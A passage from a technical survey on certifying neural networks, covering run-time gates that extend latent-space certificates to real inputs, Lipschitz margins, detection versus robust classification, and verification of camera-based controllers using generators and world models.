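the smallest number that no error in the region exceeds. Their method writes the network, the region and the statement "the error is greater than t" as a set of linear conditions. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether such conditions can all hold at once, then either finds an input with an error above t or proves that there is none. Repeating this for different values of t narrows down the worst case.

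One illustration is a tiny network with a single hidden neuron, h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and output (2h, −2h). If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the input with the largest ℓ∞ error is (1, −1), which the network reconstructs as (4, −4), an error of 3. The method requires ReLU or linear neurons, the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, and a region made of flat-sided shapes.

Böing and colleagues used a solver to bound the worst-case reconstruction error of autoencoders with 35 inputs and five hidden neurons, trained on noisy sine curves and heartbeat recordings. In one region of the sine data, the worst-case error was 0.422, to within 0.025, while the largest error they found by random sampling was 0.255. A threshold of 0.3 would have looked safe in the sampled tests but wrongly rejected some inputs in the region. Sampling gave a lower figure than the solver in all twelve comparisons. The solver could not handle networks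 for datasets as large as MNIST, but newer verifiers work on much bigger networks and could be tried on the same problem. The proof bounds the error only inside the region the user drew around the normal data, so the autoencoder could also reconstruct inputs outside that region well.

Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, proved a lower bound by changing the autoencoder. Their detector, DIFFINT, works on tables of numbers scaled between −1 and 1. Each latent unit is a box with a range for every feature, and the code records how well an input fits each box compared with the others. Far outside all the boxes, these relative fits stop changing as the input moves further away, so the code settles near a fixed value f₀. The decoder g then gives nearly the same output, g(f₀), for all such distant inputs.

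For an input x with d features, the mean absolute error MAE satisfies

MAE(x) ≥ (1/d)·‖x − g(f₀)‖₁ − (L/√d)·κ,

where κ bounds the distance between the code of x and f₀, and L is the most by which the decoder can stretch distances. With one feature, x = 0.9, g(f₀) = 0.1 and a correction term of 0.1, the error must be at least 0.7. Diop and Plantevit describe f₀ as a single code, but by their formula it depends on which side of the boxes x lies in each feature, so the bound needs the f₀ for that combination of sides.

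The theorem requires that, in every feature the boxes constrain, x lie beyond all of them on the same side. This excludes gaps between clusters, where the two-moons generator goes wrong. It also excludes the usual kind of anomaly, which has a few strange features and many ordinary ones. For such anomalies, the best-matching boxes lose influence, but Diop and Plantevit prove no bound on the error.

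The decoder also needs a known value of L, which comes from limiting its weights. Limiting the weights lowered the mean area under the ROC curve across six datasets from 0.908 to 0.851. The drop ranged from 0.010 on the Pima dataset (0.696 to 0.686) to 0.147 on a dataset of glass types (0.891 to 0.744). The inequality held for every test point outside the boxes, including points that did not meet the theorem's assumptions, though it is not proven for those points.

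The gate is certain to reject any input whose bound is above the gate's threshold. Acceptance therefore proves only that x is not a far outlier in every constrained feature at once. A photograph with one strange object has ordinary values in most of its pixels, so even an image version of this theorem would not apply to it.

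## When acceptance extends the certificate to a real input

A sound gate only has to reject every input for which the guarantee would be false. It doesn't have to tell normal inputs from attacks, which the gates in the previous sections failed to do. A gate can be sound even if its inversion is poor and the attacker knows everything about the gate. The unattributed steps below are elementary derivations, mostly from the triangle inequality, not published theorems.

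### One good code is enough

The distance from an input x to the certified images is the smallest value of ‖x − G(z)‖ over all codes z in Z. Any single code in Z gives an upper limit on it. So if the gate finds a ẑ in Z with

‖x − G(ẑ)‖ ≤ η,

then x lies in the η-neighbourhood of the certified images, however the gate found ẑ. The code is a witness. Anyone who has it can confirm the claim by running the generator once and measuring one distance, just as anyone can confirm that 8,633 = 89 × 97 without knowing how to factorise large numbers.

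Several earlier concerns therefore don't affect this claim. The gate doesn't require the nearest image, so it doesn't matter here that inverting a generator can be NP-complete. Attackers can steer the search, but an accepted x would be within η of a certified image even if they chose ẑ themselves. An attacker who resubmits an image ten times may eventually get it accepted, but the claim will still be true of that image. A poor search can only cause false rejections, because the distance it finds is never smaller than the true minimum.

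The gate has to check that ẑ lies in Z, because even an input with zero error can have an uncertified code. Restricting the search to Z is better than searching everywhere and checking afterwards. Suppose the two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 1 − z) has a certificate for codes from 0 to 0.5. The input (0.52, 0.48) has the code 0.52, which fails the check, even though the certified image (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.03 away. For the turning head, Z is a line segment in a space of 32 or 64 dimensions, and an encoder's code for a new photograph would almost never lie exactly on it, so a gate for that certificate would have to search over the position α along the segment.

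The error also has to be in a norm that the proof can use. For an image with n numbers,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖v‖∞,

so an ℓ2 error of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ error of at most 0.5. In the other direction the conversion is expensive. For a 64×64 colour portrait √n is about 111, so an ℓ∞ error of 0.01 guarantees only an ℓ2 error of at most 1.1. Distances between network features, such as LPIPS, have no general conversion of this kind. A gate that uses one may detect more attacks, but its witness doesn't place x within any known pixel distance of a certified image.

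### Passing the original input to the classifier

A pass-through gate runs f on x, so the witness is useful only if the proof also covers the images around G(ẑ). The certificate has to become

for all z in Z and all e with ‖e‖ ≤ η, f(G(z) + e) = y.

A gate that searches Z perfectly accepts every image of the form G(z) + e, so the gate is unsound if even one of those images is misclassified. A less accurate search accepts fewer of them and might happen to reject the misclassified ones. Defense-GAN relied on an imperfect search in much the same way, until attackers found images that fooled the classifier despite the search's errors.

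The latent-space certificate can hold even when the classifier mislabels an input that the gate accepts. For example, ignoring the usual limits on pixel values, let G(z) = (z, 0) and let the classifier's score be x₁ + 10x₂, where a positive score means label y. For codes in Z = [1, 2], the score is z, so it is at least 1 and the certificate holds. If the gate accepts errors of up to 0.2, it accepts (1, −0.2), which is 0.2 from the certified image (1, 0). But the score there is 1 − 2 = −1, so the label is wrong.

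The second pixel is 0 in every generated image, so its weight of 10 does not affect the certificate. Raising the weight to 1,000 would leave the certificate unchanged, but a much smaller change to the second pixel would then flip the label.

A smaller η fixes the problem. Changing the input by e changes the score by at most √(1² + 10²) · ‖e‖₂, or about 10.05‖e‖₂. The certified score is at least 1, so every η below 1/10.05 ≈ 0.0995 is sound. This limit is exact, because the point (0.990, −0.099) is 0.0995 from (1, 0) and its score is 0.

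The same example contradicts Jalal and colleagues' claim in *The Robust Manifold Defense* that if a generator's range approximates the real data well, a classifier that resists all attacks within the range has no adversarial examples near real images either. They argue this from the triangle inequality. But if the latent codes in the example run only from 1 to 2, every generated image gets label y, so no attack within the range can succeed, yet the real image (1, 0) still has an adversarial example 0.2 away. The triangle inequality limits how far apart the reconstructions are, but the classifier can still assign different labels to an image and its reconstruction.

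On MNIST, with changes of up to 1.5 in ℓ2, their training method raised accuracy under attack to 96.26%, from 91.88% for the best earlier method. However, they alternated it with ordinary adversarial training on perturbed real images, which tests the classifier outside the generator's range.

### Covering the neighbourhood

The most direct way to cover the neighbourhood is to give the verifier e as an additional input. With box bounds, this means adding η to every half-width of the box around the generator's output, then propagating the larger box through the classifier. With linear bounds, the score in the example becomes z + e₁ + 10e₂, whose lowest value is 1 − 10.05η. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for camera-based controllers, allowing for every image within a fixed distance of a generated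 one.

Including e makes the problem much larger. The turning-head certificate would go from one free number, α, to 12,289. Splitting Z into smaller pieces tightens the bounds on G(z) but doesn't make e smaller. ApproxLine also loses much of its advantage, because the set to certify is no longer a line once there is a ball around every point.

A developer who already has a latent-space certificate may be able to reuse it. The margin m(x) is the score of the required label minus the highest other score. Suppose the verifier has shown that the margin is at least m₀ on every certified image, and that the margin can't change by more than L times the distance between two inputs. L is then a Lipschitz constant of the margin, and for every accepted x

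m(x) ≥ m(G(ẑ)) − L‖x − G(ẑ)‖ ≥ m₀ − Lη.

The label is right whenever m₀ > Lη. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the standard version of this rule for a classifier whose whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L. In the ℓ2 norm, the safe distance is the margin divided by √2·L. The √2 is needed because the difference between two scores can change by √2 times as much as the list does when one score rises and the other falls.

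A usable L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a sound bound, but usually one that is far too large. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 3 give L = 59,049, so a margin of 1 would allow an η of only 0.000017. L needs to hold only inside the η-neighbourhood, because the straight line from G(ẑ) to x stays inside it. A verifier can therefore look for a smaller local bound.

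It has to be a proven upper bound, however. Comparing the scores of a few nearby images gives an estimate that may be too low. Zhang and colleagues used such estimates to detect attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. Their detectors rejected every attack in the test, but the estimate was high enough to prove the rejection for only 62% to 83% of them, depending on the detector and the budget. Checking whether the estimate is high enough requires the clean original, which isn't available for a live input.

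Even with a good L, the safe η can be very small. A linear detector with 12,288 weights of plus or minus 0.01 has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 0.01 × √12,288, or about 1.1. If its certified score is at least 1, η has to stay below about 0.9. Spread evenly over the image, an error of that size changes each pixel value by only 0.008, or about two of 256 brightness levels. A reconstruction that is off by 0.05 in every pixel value has an ℓ2 error of 5.5, about six times the limit.

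Checking each input separately avoids some unnecessary rejections. A gate with a fixed η must allow for the largest error it accepts and the smallest margin anywhere in Z. A per-input gate can instead use the actual error r = ‖x − G(ẑ)‖ at run time and verify a ball of that radius around G(ẑ). In the two-pixel example, (2, −0.15) has r = 0.15 and its reconstruction has a margin of 2. This exceeds 10.05 × 0.15 ≈ 1.5, so the per-input gate can accept this input, which the fixed limit of 0.0995 rules out. It still rejects (1, −0.15), whose reconstruction has a margin of only 1. That rejection is correct because the input's score is −0.5.

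The gate could learn the label of x alone by running f on x. The ball becomes useful when x might be an altered version of a clean image x₀ at most ε away. Then x₀ lies within r + ε of G(ẑ), and a proof for a ball of that radius shows that the alteration didn't change the label. But the ball of radius ε around x lies inside that larger ball, so verifying it is easier and proves the same thing. The generator then contributes only the required label y, known because ẑ is in Z_y.

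The results from Zhang and colleagues also suggest how many clean images such a gate would reject, even without a generator. SortNet is designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the margin determines the distance within which its label provably stays the same. A gate that rejects every input where this distance is below ε catches every successful attack of size ε. On CIFAR-10 it rejected 22% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 59% at 0.3, 86% at 0.5 and all of them at 1.0.

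Zhang and colleagues report lower figures for their own test on the same network, such as 10.5% at 0.1 and 58.5% at 0.5. Under their definitions, both tests reject an input when its margin is below √2·L·ε, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

A gate rejects fewer clean images when the classifier has larger margins. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples, the share of clean images rejected at a budget of 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%. That test used their estimated constants, so the result is not fully certified.

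### Classifying the reconstruction instead

An invert-and-classify scheme needs no proof about the η-neighbourhood and no Lipschitz constant, but an attacker may still be able to move the code from one class's certified set to another's.

Suppose again that G(z) = (z, 0), with codes from 1 to 2 certified for class A and codes from 3 to 4 certified for class B. The gate accepts inputs within η = 0.2 of a certified image. The clean input (2.2, 0) is 0.2 from the certified image (2, 0), so the gate accepts it and the answer is A. An attacker adds (0.6, 0) to get (2.8, 0), which is 0.2 from the certified image (3, 0), so the gate accepts it and the answer is B. If the image still shows an A, this certified answer is wrong.

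By the triangle inequality, if the gate accepts both a clean input and an altered one at most ε away, their reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart. Let D be the smallest distance between certified images of different classes. If D > 2η + ε, both reconstructions must belong to the same class, so the attacker can cause a rejection but not a different answer. In the example, D is 1 and 2η is 0.4, so the scheme withstands every change smaller than 0.6, which is exactly the size of the attack above.

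This protects only clean images that the gate would accept. The input (2.4, 0) is 0.4 from the nearest certified image, so the gate rejects it. If it shows an A, an attacker can get the answer B by moving it only 0.4, to (2.8, 0). Covering such images as well would require every real image of one class to be more than η + ε from the certified images of all other classes. A verifier can't prove that, because it has no description of every real image.

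One option is to try to prove a lower bound on D, which involves only the generator. With 64 latent dimensions, a pair of codes has 128 free numbers, far fewer than the 12,288 in e. Jalal and colleagues instead tested the classifier by searching for near-identical generated portraits that get different labels. They call this attack "overpowered" because it also lets the attacker choose the results of the inversion. If every pair of generated images at most 2η + ε apart gets similar outputs, the scheme is robust whatever codes the inversion returns. But failing to find a bad pair doesn't prove that there are none.

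In the CelebA portrait experiments, 2η + ε was set to about 1.57, an average difference of 0.014 per number in the image. Adversarial training on pairs within this distance reduced the share that got different gender labels from 57% to 22%. Even with no attacker (ε = 0), η would have to be below 0.79, or about 0.007 per number, to stay within the limit.

Some evidence suggests that real classes are far enough apart for the ε part of the condition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in standard datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the distances were larger than the usual attack budgets.

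A gate needs a larger separation than that, because the separation must also cover 2η. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞. If a single pixel of a typical reconstruction is off by 0.5, perhaps at the edge of a pen stroke, η must be at least 0.5 and no D can be large enough. Generated images can also lie much closer together than real ones, because a continuous generator with a connected latent space fills the gaps between classes. The developer would have to leave the codes for those in-between images out of every certified set.

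An invert-and-classify scheme can also protect a pass-through gate. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compare defences that detect bad inputs with defences that try to answer them correctly, allowing both kinds to refuse an input. They prove that, for classification, one kind exists exactly when the other does, with about the same computing time and amount of data. They turn a defence that corrects answers into a detector by running it alongside the original classifier and flagging the input if the two disagree. This works because each input has only one right answer, so if the defence is right and the classifier is wrong, their answers must differ.

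In this setting, the gate runs f on both x and G(ẑ) and accepts only if the labels match. It rejects (1, −0.2) in the first example because the input scores −1 and the reconstruction scores 1. When the gate accepts x, the answer on x is as trustworthy as the answer on the reconstruction, with no proof about the neighbourhood. The stronger proof adds an assurance, before deployment, that the two labels will match for every input within η of a certified image. This is valuable for a system that can't just stop when it rejects an input, such as a car's controller.

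### Distance and the true label

None of these conditions establishes that x shows what the label y describes. In the earlier example, where the reconstruction loses a man's glasses, x and G(ẑ) still share a label for a hair-colour detector but not for a glasses detector, although the distance between them is the same in both cases.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a related result about distances in general. They call a distance aligned with a task if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. Finding such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because one could then correctly classify every new image by keeping one labelled example of each class and using the label of the nearest.

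A gate can use a distance that isn't fully aligned with human perception, as long as every image within η of a certified image for class y really belongs to class y. That may well be true for a small enough η, but it is an assumption about how people would classify the images, and neither the certificate nor the reconstruction error tests it.

Tramèr and colleagues show that the assumption can fail at distances researchers have used for certificates. They altered MNIST digits to look like other digits, then asked several people to label the results. An alteration succeeded if more than 70% agreed on a new label. To find small alterations automatically, they took the nearest training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it. This succeeded for 21% of digits with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and for 37% with a limit of 0.4. Alterations made by hand succeeded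 for 88% at the 0.4 limit.

They then tested a classifier with a certificate for changes of up to 0.4, which covered 87% of the MNIST test images. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatic alterations and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were correct because the classifier's label stayed the same, but the right label had changed, so a larger certified neighbourhood is not always better.

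In larger images, the reconstruction error a gate has to tolerate can be large enough to change the subject of the image. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple with a change of ℓ2 norm 19. A reconstruction of a 224×224 colour image that is off by 0.05 in every value also has an ℓ2 error of about 19. A gate loose enough to accept that reconstruction could also accept a picture of a pineapple whose reconstruction shows a goldfinch.

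Separation between the certified classes makes the assumption easier to test. If the separation D is greater than 2η + ε, every accepted image within ε of an accepted clean image gets the same answer as the clean image. That answer is right if the scheme labels the clean image correctly and a change of size ε is too small to alter what the image shows. We can use ordinary test data to measure how often the scheme labels clean images correctly. If it labels 1,000 accepted test images without a mistake, its error rate on accepted images from the same source is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is statistical evidence, not a proof, but an attacker can't make the error rate worse without exceeding ε or starting from clean images that are unusual or that the gate would have rejected.

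### What a sound gate would imply for robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that a gate's ability to refuse difficult inputs makes robustness only somewhat easier to achieve. In that paper, a detector is a classifier that may also reject inputs. It counts as robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each image within ε of x. Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything.

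Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same clean images at distance ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on an input x̂ and returns the detector's label if it accepts x̂. Otherwise, the classifier looks for any accepted image within ε/2 of x̂ and returns that image's label.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of a clean image x on which the detector is robust. The search is sure to find an accepted image, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x, where every accepted image has the right label. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

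For a neural network, this search is usually far too slow to carry out reliably. For an invert-and-classify gate with D > 2η + ε, however, it amounts to raising the threshold from η to η + ε/2. Every input within ε/2 of an accepted clean image is then within the new threshold of a certified image of the right class. It can't also be within the threshold of a certified image of another class, because the two certified images would then be at most 2η + ε apart. In the example with classes A and B, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.5 give a new threshold of 0.45. The gate then accepts points on the line up to 2.45 as A and from 2.55 as B, so a clean input at 2.2 can move by 0.25 in either direction and still be classified as A.

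A sound gate of this kind that accepts most clean images would therefore nearly solve robust classification too. The only obstacle left would be the search, which must find a certified image within the new threshold whenever one exists.

Tramèr uses the result to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at the time reached about 79% at that distance. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of at least 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that distance. This doesn't prove the claims false, because a slow classifier could be more robust than the existing ones. But Tramèr argues that lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack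 of computing power does. Most of the 14 evaluations also had not used adaptive attacks.

With certified defences the argument is weaker, because unlimited computing power could certify any robust classifier by checking every point around each image. The published results still fit the pattern closely, with the option to reject roughly doubling the distance for the same accuracy. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier reached 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%.

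The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepts both a clean image and an altered one at most ε away. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so it must share both their labels, and the labels must be the same. (This proof needs a distance with midpoints, which every norm has.)

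For SortNet, this means a gate for attacks of size 0.2 can reject inputs with a certified radius below 0.1 instead of 0.2, and it would then reject 22% of clean CIFAR-10 images. But the smaller radius protects only clean images that the gate would accept. An attacker who starts from one of the rejected 22% might turn it into an image that the gate accepts and the classifier gets wrong. The stricter rule would have prevented this.

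## Certificates that include a margin around generated images

A gate with threshold η can extend a latent-space certificate to real inputs if the proof covers the whole η-neighbourhood of the generated images, but the gate will accept few inputs if real images seldom come that close to generated ones. Developers therefore need to know how far real images usually are from generated ones and whether a verifier can cover that distance. Most of the evidence comes from controllers that turn camera images into steering or braking commands. Small errors can build up in these systems because each command changes where the vehicle is when the camera takes the next image. Researchers account for this by computing the reachable set at each step t, which contains every state, such as a position and heading, that the vehicle could be in after t steps.

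### Measuring the gap on a runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues verified a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. They took wing-camera images from a flight simulator and shrank them to 8×16 greyscale pixels. Their generator takes the aircraft's state (its distance from the centreline and its heading error) and two latent numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large range of starting states. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it also reaches a small area near the centre within 16 seconds.

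The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues also measured how close these images come to the camera's. For each camera image, they computed the ℓ2 distance to the nearest image the generator can produce for the same state. Recall is the share of camera images for which this distance is at most a chosen r_max. They searched for the nearest image with a neural network verifier, which, unlike gradient descent, can find the true minimum to within a set tolerance. This search is practical because the generator has only two latent variables.

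The two generators compared were both small stand-ins for a larger GAN that most verifiers could not handle. The first was trained to imitate the larger GAN's images. Camera images were generally closer to its range than to the second generator's, and the distances varied less. The second was trained against the larger GAN's discriminator and suffered from mode collapse, producing only views between the centreline dashes. The camera image farthest from its range showed long stretches of dash that the generator left out. For the first generator, the worst mismatch was a runway edge line at a slightly different angle.

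On this scale, a distance of 1 could mean one pixel changing from white to black, or all 128 pixels changing by about 0.09. The measurements come from the training images, so distances for new images may be larger. Katz and colleagues also used recall to help choose the certified latent set. The generator produced odd artefacts near the edges of the latent range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8 and found that recall barely fell. Their proof does not include a margin for the remaining distance.

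### A proof with a margin

Ma and colleagues did add one. Let h(s, ω) be the camera's image in state s under conditions ω, such as the lighting. They assume that for every s and ω there is a latent code z with

‖h(s, ω) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the generator's worst error, not an attack budget. The verifier computes a reachable set by allowing every image within ε of some G(s, z) in each state s. Ma and colleagues prove by induction that this set contains every state the real system can reach. The real system and the verifier's model start in the same state. If the true state at step t is in the computed set, the camera's image lies within ε of a generated image for that state, so the verifier has already accounted for the controller's command, and the next state is in the next computed set.

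A second theorem extends the result from individual starting states to a whole population. If |V| of N randomly sampled starting states pass the verification, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

|V|/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

Ma and colleagues sampled 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence the second term is 0.030, so even if all 2,000 passed, the result would guarantee safety for only 97.0% of starting states. They sampled only the starting states, and for each one that passes, the proof covers all latent codes at every step.

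The guarantee depends on ε, but Ma and colleagues report neither a value for it nor a measurement of the gap. They tested a simulated aircraft, a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale car on a physical track, again with 8×16 greyscale images. For the physical car, they adapted the generator using 400 labelled photographs. They argue that the assumption holds given enough training data and a flexible enough generator. But it covers all possible conditions, so testing can't confirm it. The largest distance in a sample is only a lower limit on ε, because an untested condition, such as a smear on the lens, could produce a larger one.

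### The gate doesn't know the true state

A run-time gate can't check the assumption for each image, because the assumption is about how close the camera's image is to images generated for the true state, and the gate receives only the image, not the state. The nearest generated image may belong to a different state.

Suppose a car's state is its offset s from the centre of a lane, its image is a single number, and G(s, z) = s + z with z between −0.05 and 0.05. Given an image x, the controller moves the car by −x. With generated images, the new offset is s − (s + z) = −z, so the car always ends up within 0.05 of the centre. Suppose the true offset is 0.5 and glare changes the image to 0.2. The nearest image G can generate for the true state is 0.45, which differs from the real image by 0.25. But a gate that searches over all states finds s = 0.2 and z = 0, measures an error of zero, and accepts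 the image. The car moves to 0.3, six times as far from the centre as the proof allows. On the runway, an edge line at the wrong angle might match a generated image for another heading in the same way.

A positioning system could narrow down the true state. Alternatively, the gate could use only states in the current reachable set R_t, and the verifier could combine every state in R_t with every image that belongs to any state in R_t. If R_t runs from 0.4 to 0.5, the generated images run from 0.35 to 0.55, so a gate with a small η rejects the glare image. Ignoring η, the new offset lies between 0.4 − 0.55 = −0.15 and 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. If the true state starts inside the reachable set and the model of the car's motion is right, the same induction as before shows that the true state stays inside the reachable sets as long as the gate accepts every image. This approach needs no assumption about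 the camera, but the reachable set in this example is three times as wide.

Some verifiers already combine states and commands this way. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) compute the range of commands for a box of states and then apply that whole range to the whole box. Katz and colleagues do the same within each small cell of states. With such a proof, a monitor could skip the reconstruction and check whether the controller's command lies in the range verified for R_t. This check would accept every image that the gate accepts, and perhaps more. The pixel margin is still useful before deployment because it shows which images are certain to pass.

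### Learned perturbation sets

For classifiers, the hidden quantity is usually the clean version of the image. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, trained generators on pairs of images, one of which is a changed version of the other, such as the same scene in different light. Given a clean image x, the generator g produces the set

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ρ },

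where ρ limits the latent code. Their main requirement, which they call the necessary subset property, is that S(x) contain an image within a stated error of the real changed version.

They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder meets this requirement if its training objective is good enough. To bound the error, suppose the squared error averages 2 over the encoder's codes for a pair, and a ball contains 90% of those codes by probability. Some code in the ball must then have an error of at most 2/0.9, or about 2.2, because otherwise the average would be above 2. The rest of the proof bounds how large ρ must be for S(x) to include such a code. This bound depends on the KL divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution of codes for the pair differs from the model's distribution of codes given only the clean image.

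The required ρ can be large. One term in the bound is at least √(2·KL), which is about 11.8 at the average KL divergence of 69.3 for corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The theorem also covers only pairs for which the objective is good, so it does not guarantee that a new photograph will have a close match.

On test images, the average approximation error was a per-pixel mean squared error of 0.11 for rotated, scaled and shifted MNIST digits. It was 0.005 for CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as fog and blur, and 0.006 for real scenes photographed under 25 kinds of lighting. The error also depends on the quality of the search. For the digits, the encoder's code alone gave an error of 0.29, and 50 steps of gradient descent lowered it to 0.11.

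Converting these figures into ℓ2 distances isn't safe. Another MNIST test added noise of at most 0.3 to each pixel. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, returning the clean image unchanged would give a squared error of at most 0.09, yet the reported errors are 0.25 and 0.27. Wong and Kolter probably used a different pixel scale in that test, and they may have done so for the other datasets.

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues proved that classifiers give the right label throughout such sets. They had to extend existing verifiers because image generators often end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, which earlier methods bounded only loosely. Their verifier starts with straight-line bounds on each sigmoid. When it finds a possible counterexample that the real network does not produce, it tightens the bounds around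 that point and tries again.

For fog on CIFAR-10, the largest latent radius they could certify averaged between 0.17 and 0.29, depending on the networks. They certified 84 of 100 images with ρ = 0.1 but only 11 with ρ = 0.5. For blur, they certified 94 images with ρ = 0.5. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 model, which covers twelve corruptions at once, a radius of 2.7 includes only a quarter of the latent codes for real corrupted images, and a radius of 10.2 includes three quarters. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different generators, but the certified sets may leave out most real foggy images.

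Even a proof for a large radius would not directly help a run-time gate, because Wu and colleagues certify the set around one known clean image. A camera in fog captures only the foggy image, so the gate would have to search a library of certified clean images for one whose set comes close enough to the foggy image. Wu and colleagues also warn that the conditions in Wong and Kolter's theorem may not hold in practice, and recommend that people inspect the generated images.

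### World models

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces GANs with small world models, which are networks trained to predict what a system will observe. In the paper's model of colour images for an emergency-braking system, the only latent number is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. A certificate for this latent set therefore corresponds to a stated range of lighting, whereas a GAN's latent numbers have no direct physical meaning.

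They compared each generator's output with simulated camera images that their world models had not been trained on. For the colour braking images, the root mean square error per pixel value was 0.118 for the world model and 0.191 for a GAN with over 130 times as many parameters. For greyscale versions, the errors were 0.167 and 0.186.

To verify the braking system, Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With the greyscale GAN, an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Their method decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes in the other 3,464. With the colour world model it decided over 80%, and nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed. So the only complete result is for the greyscale GAN, which imitates the camera poorly. A high share of decided cells shows that the verifier works well on the generator, but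 is no evidence that the generator resembles the camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links the two.

Geng and colleagues removed the latent numbers, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. On four simulated control tasks, it had lower image errors and much tighter reachable sets than a GAN. Within a fixed computing time, their best method left about 1% of the starting states undecided for a car climbing a hill, 4% for a pendulum, 8% for a pole balanced on a cart, and 56% for a braking car. But a generator without latent numbers can't represent changes in lighting at a given state, so a pixel margin would have to cover those changes.

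Geng and colleagues train the generator both to match the camera's image and to produce images that lead to the same command, so the gap could be measured in commands instead of pixels. In the braking task, the average difference in the brake command, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.025. When they gave the command goal far more weight, the mean squared image error rose from 0.0076 to 0.0211, but the command error stayed about the same. Pixel error can therefore greatly overstate how much a mismatch affects the controller's command. A margin on the brake command would also add one free variable to the proof instead of 9,216. However, 0.025 is an average, and a sound proof needs an upper limit or a run-time check.

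### Errors compared with provable radii

If the root mean square error over an image with n numbers is r, the ℓ2 distance is r√n. The table gives the published errors as ℓ2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Task and generator | Numbers per image | Error per number | ℓ2 distance | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, GAN stand-in | 128 | 0.041 | 0.46 | Akinwande and colleagues |
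| Runway, best world model | 128 | 0.032 | 0.36 | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Braking, greyscale world model | 1,024 | 0.167 | 5.3 | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Braking, colour world model | 3,072 | 0.118 | 6.5 | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Pendulum, no latent numbers | 9,216 | 0.028 | 2.7 | Geng and colleagues |
| Braking, no latent numbers | 9,216 | 0.089 | 8.6 | Geng and colleagues |

These distances compare the camera's image with one generated image for the same state. If the generator has latent variables that can be adjusted, its nearest image may be closer. But the distances are for typical images, and a gate that has to accept nearly all images needs a larger threshold. The runway GAN was also trained on the test images, which probably makes its distances smaller than they would be on new images.

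SortNet, the CIFAR-10 classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1, gives a rough idea of how large a margin can be proved in the same norm. Its inputs have 3,072 numbers, the same as the colour braking images. Its certified ℓ2 radius was at least 0.5 for only 14% of clean images, and the colour world model's typical error is 6.5, 13 times that radius. An error of 0.5 would require the generator to be accurate to about 0.009 per number, or a little over two of 256 brightness levels. SortNet can certify radii as large as the runway errors, 0.36 and 0.46, for some images.

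Using the ℓ∞ norm doesn't solve the problem. The largest error in an image is never smaller than the root mean square error, so for a typical colour braking image it is at least about 0.118, or 30/255. The certified CIFAR-10 classifier discussed earlier had 33% accuracy at a radius of 8/255. Wu and colleagues tested their verifier on ordinary sigmoid networks with pixel radii of 0.012 to 0.015. Even if these are ℓ∞ radii, the most generous reading, they are only about a tenth of the minimum for a typical braking image.

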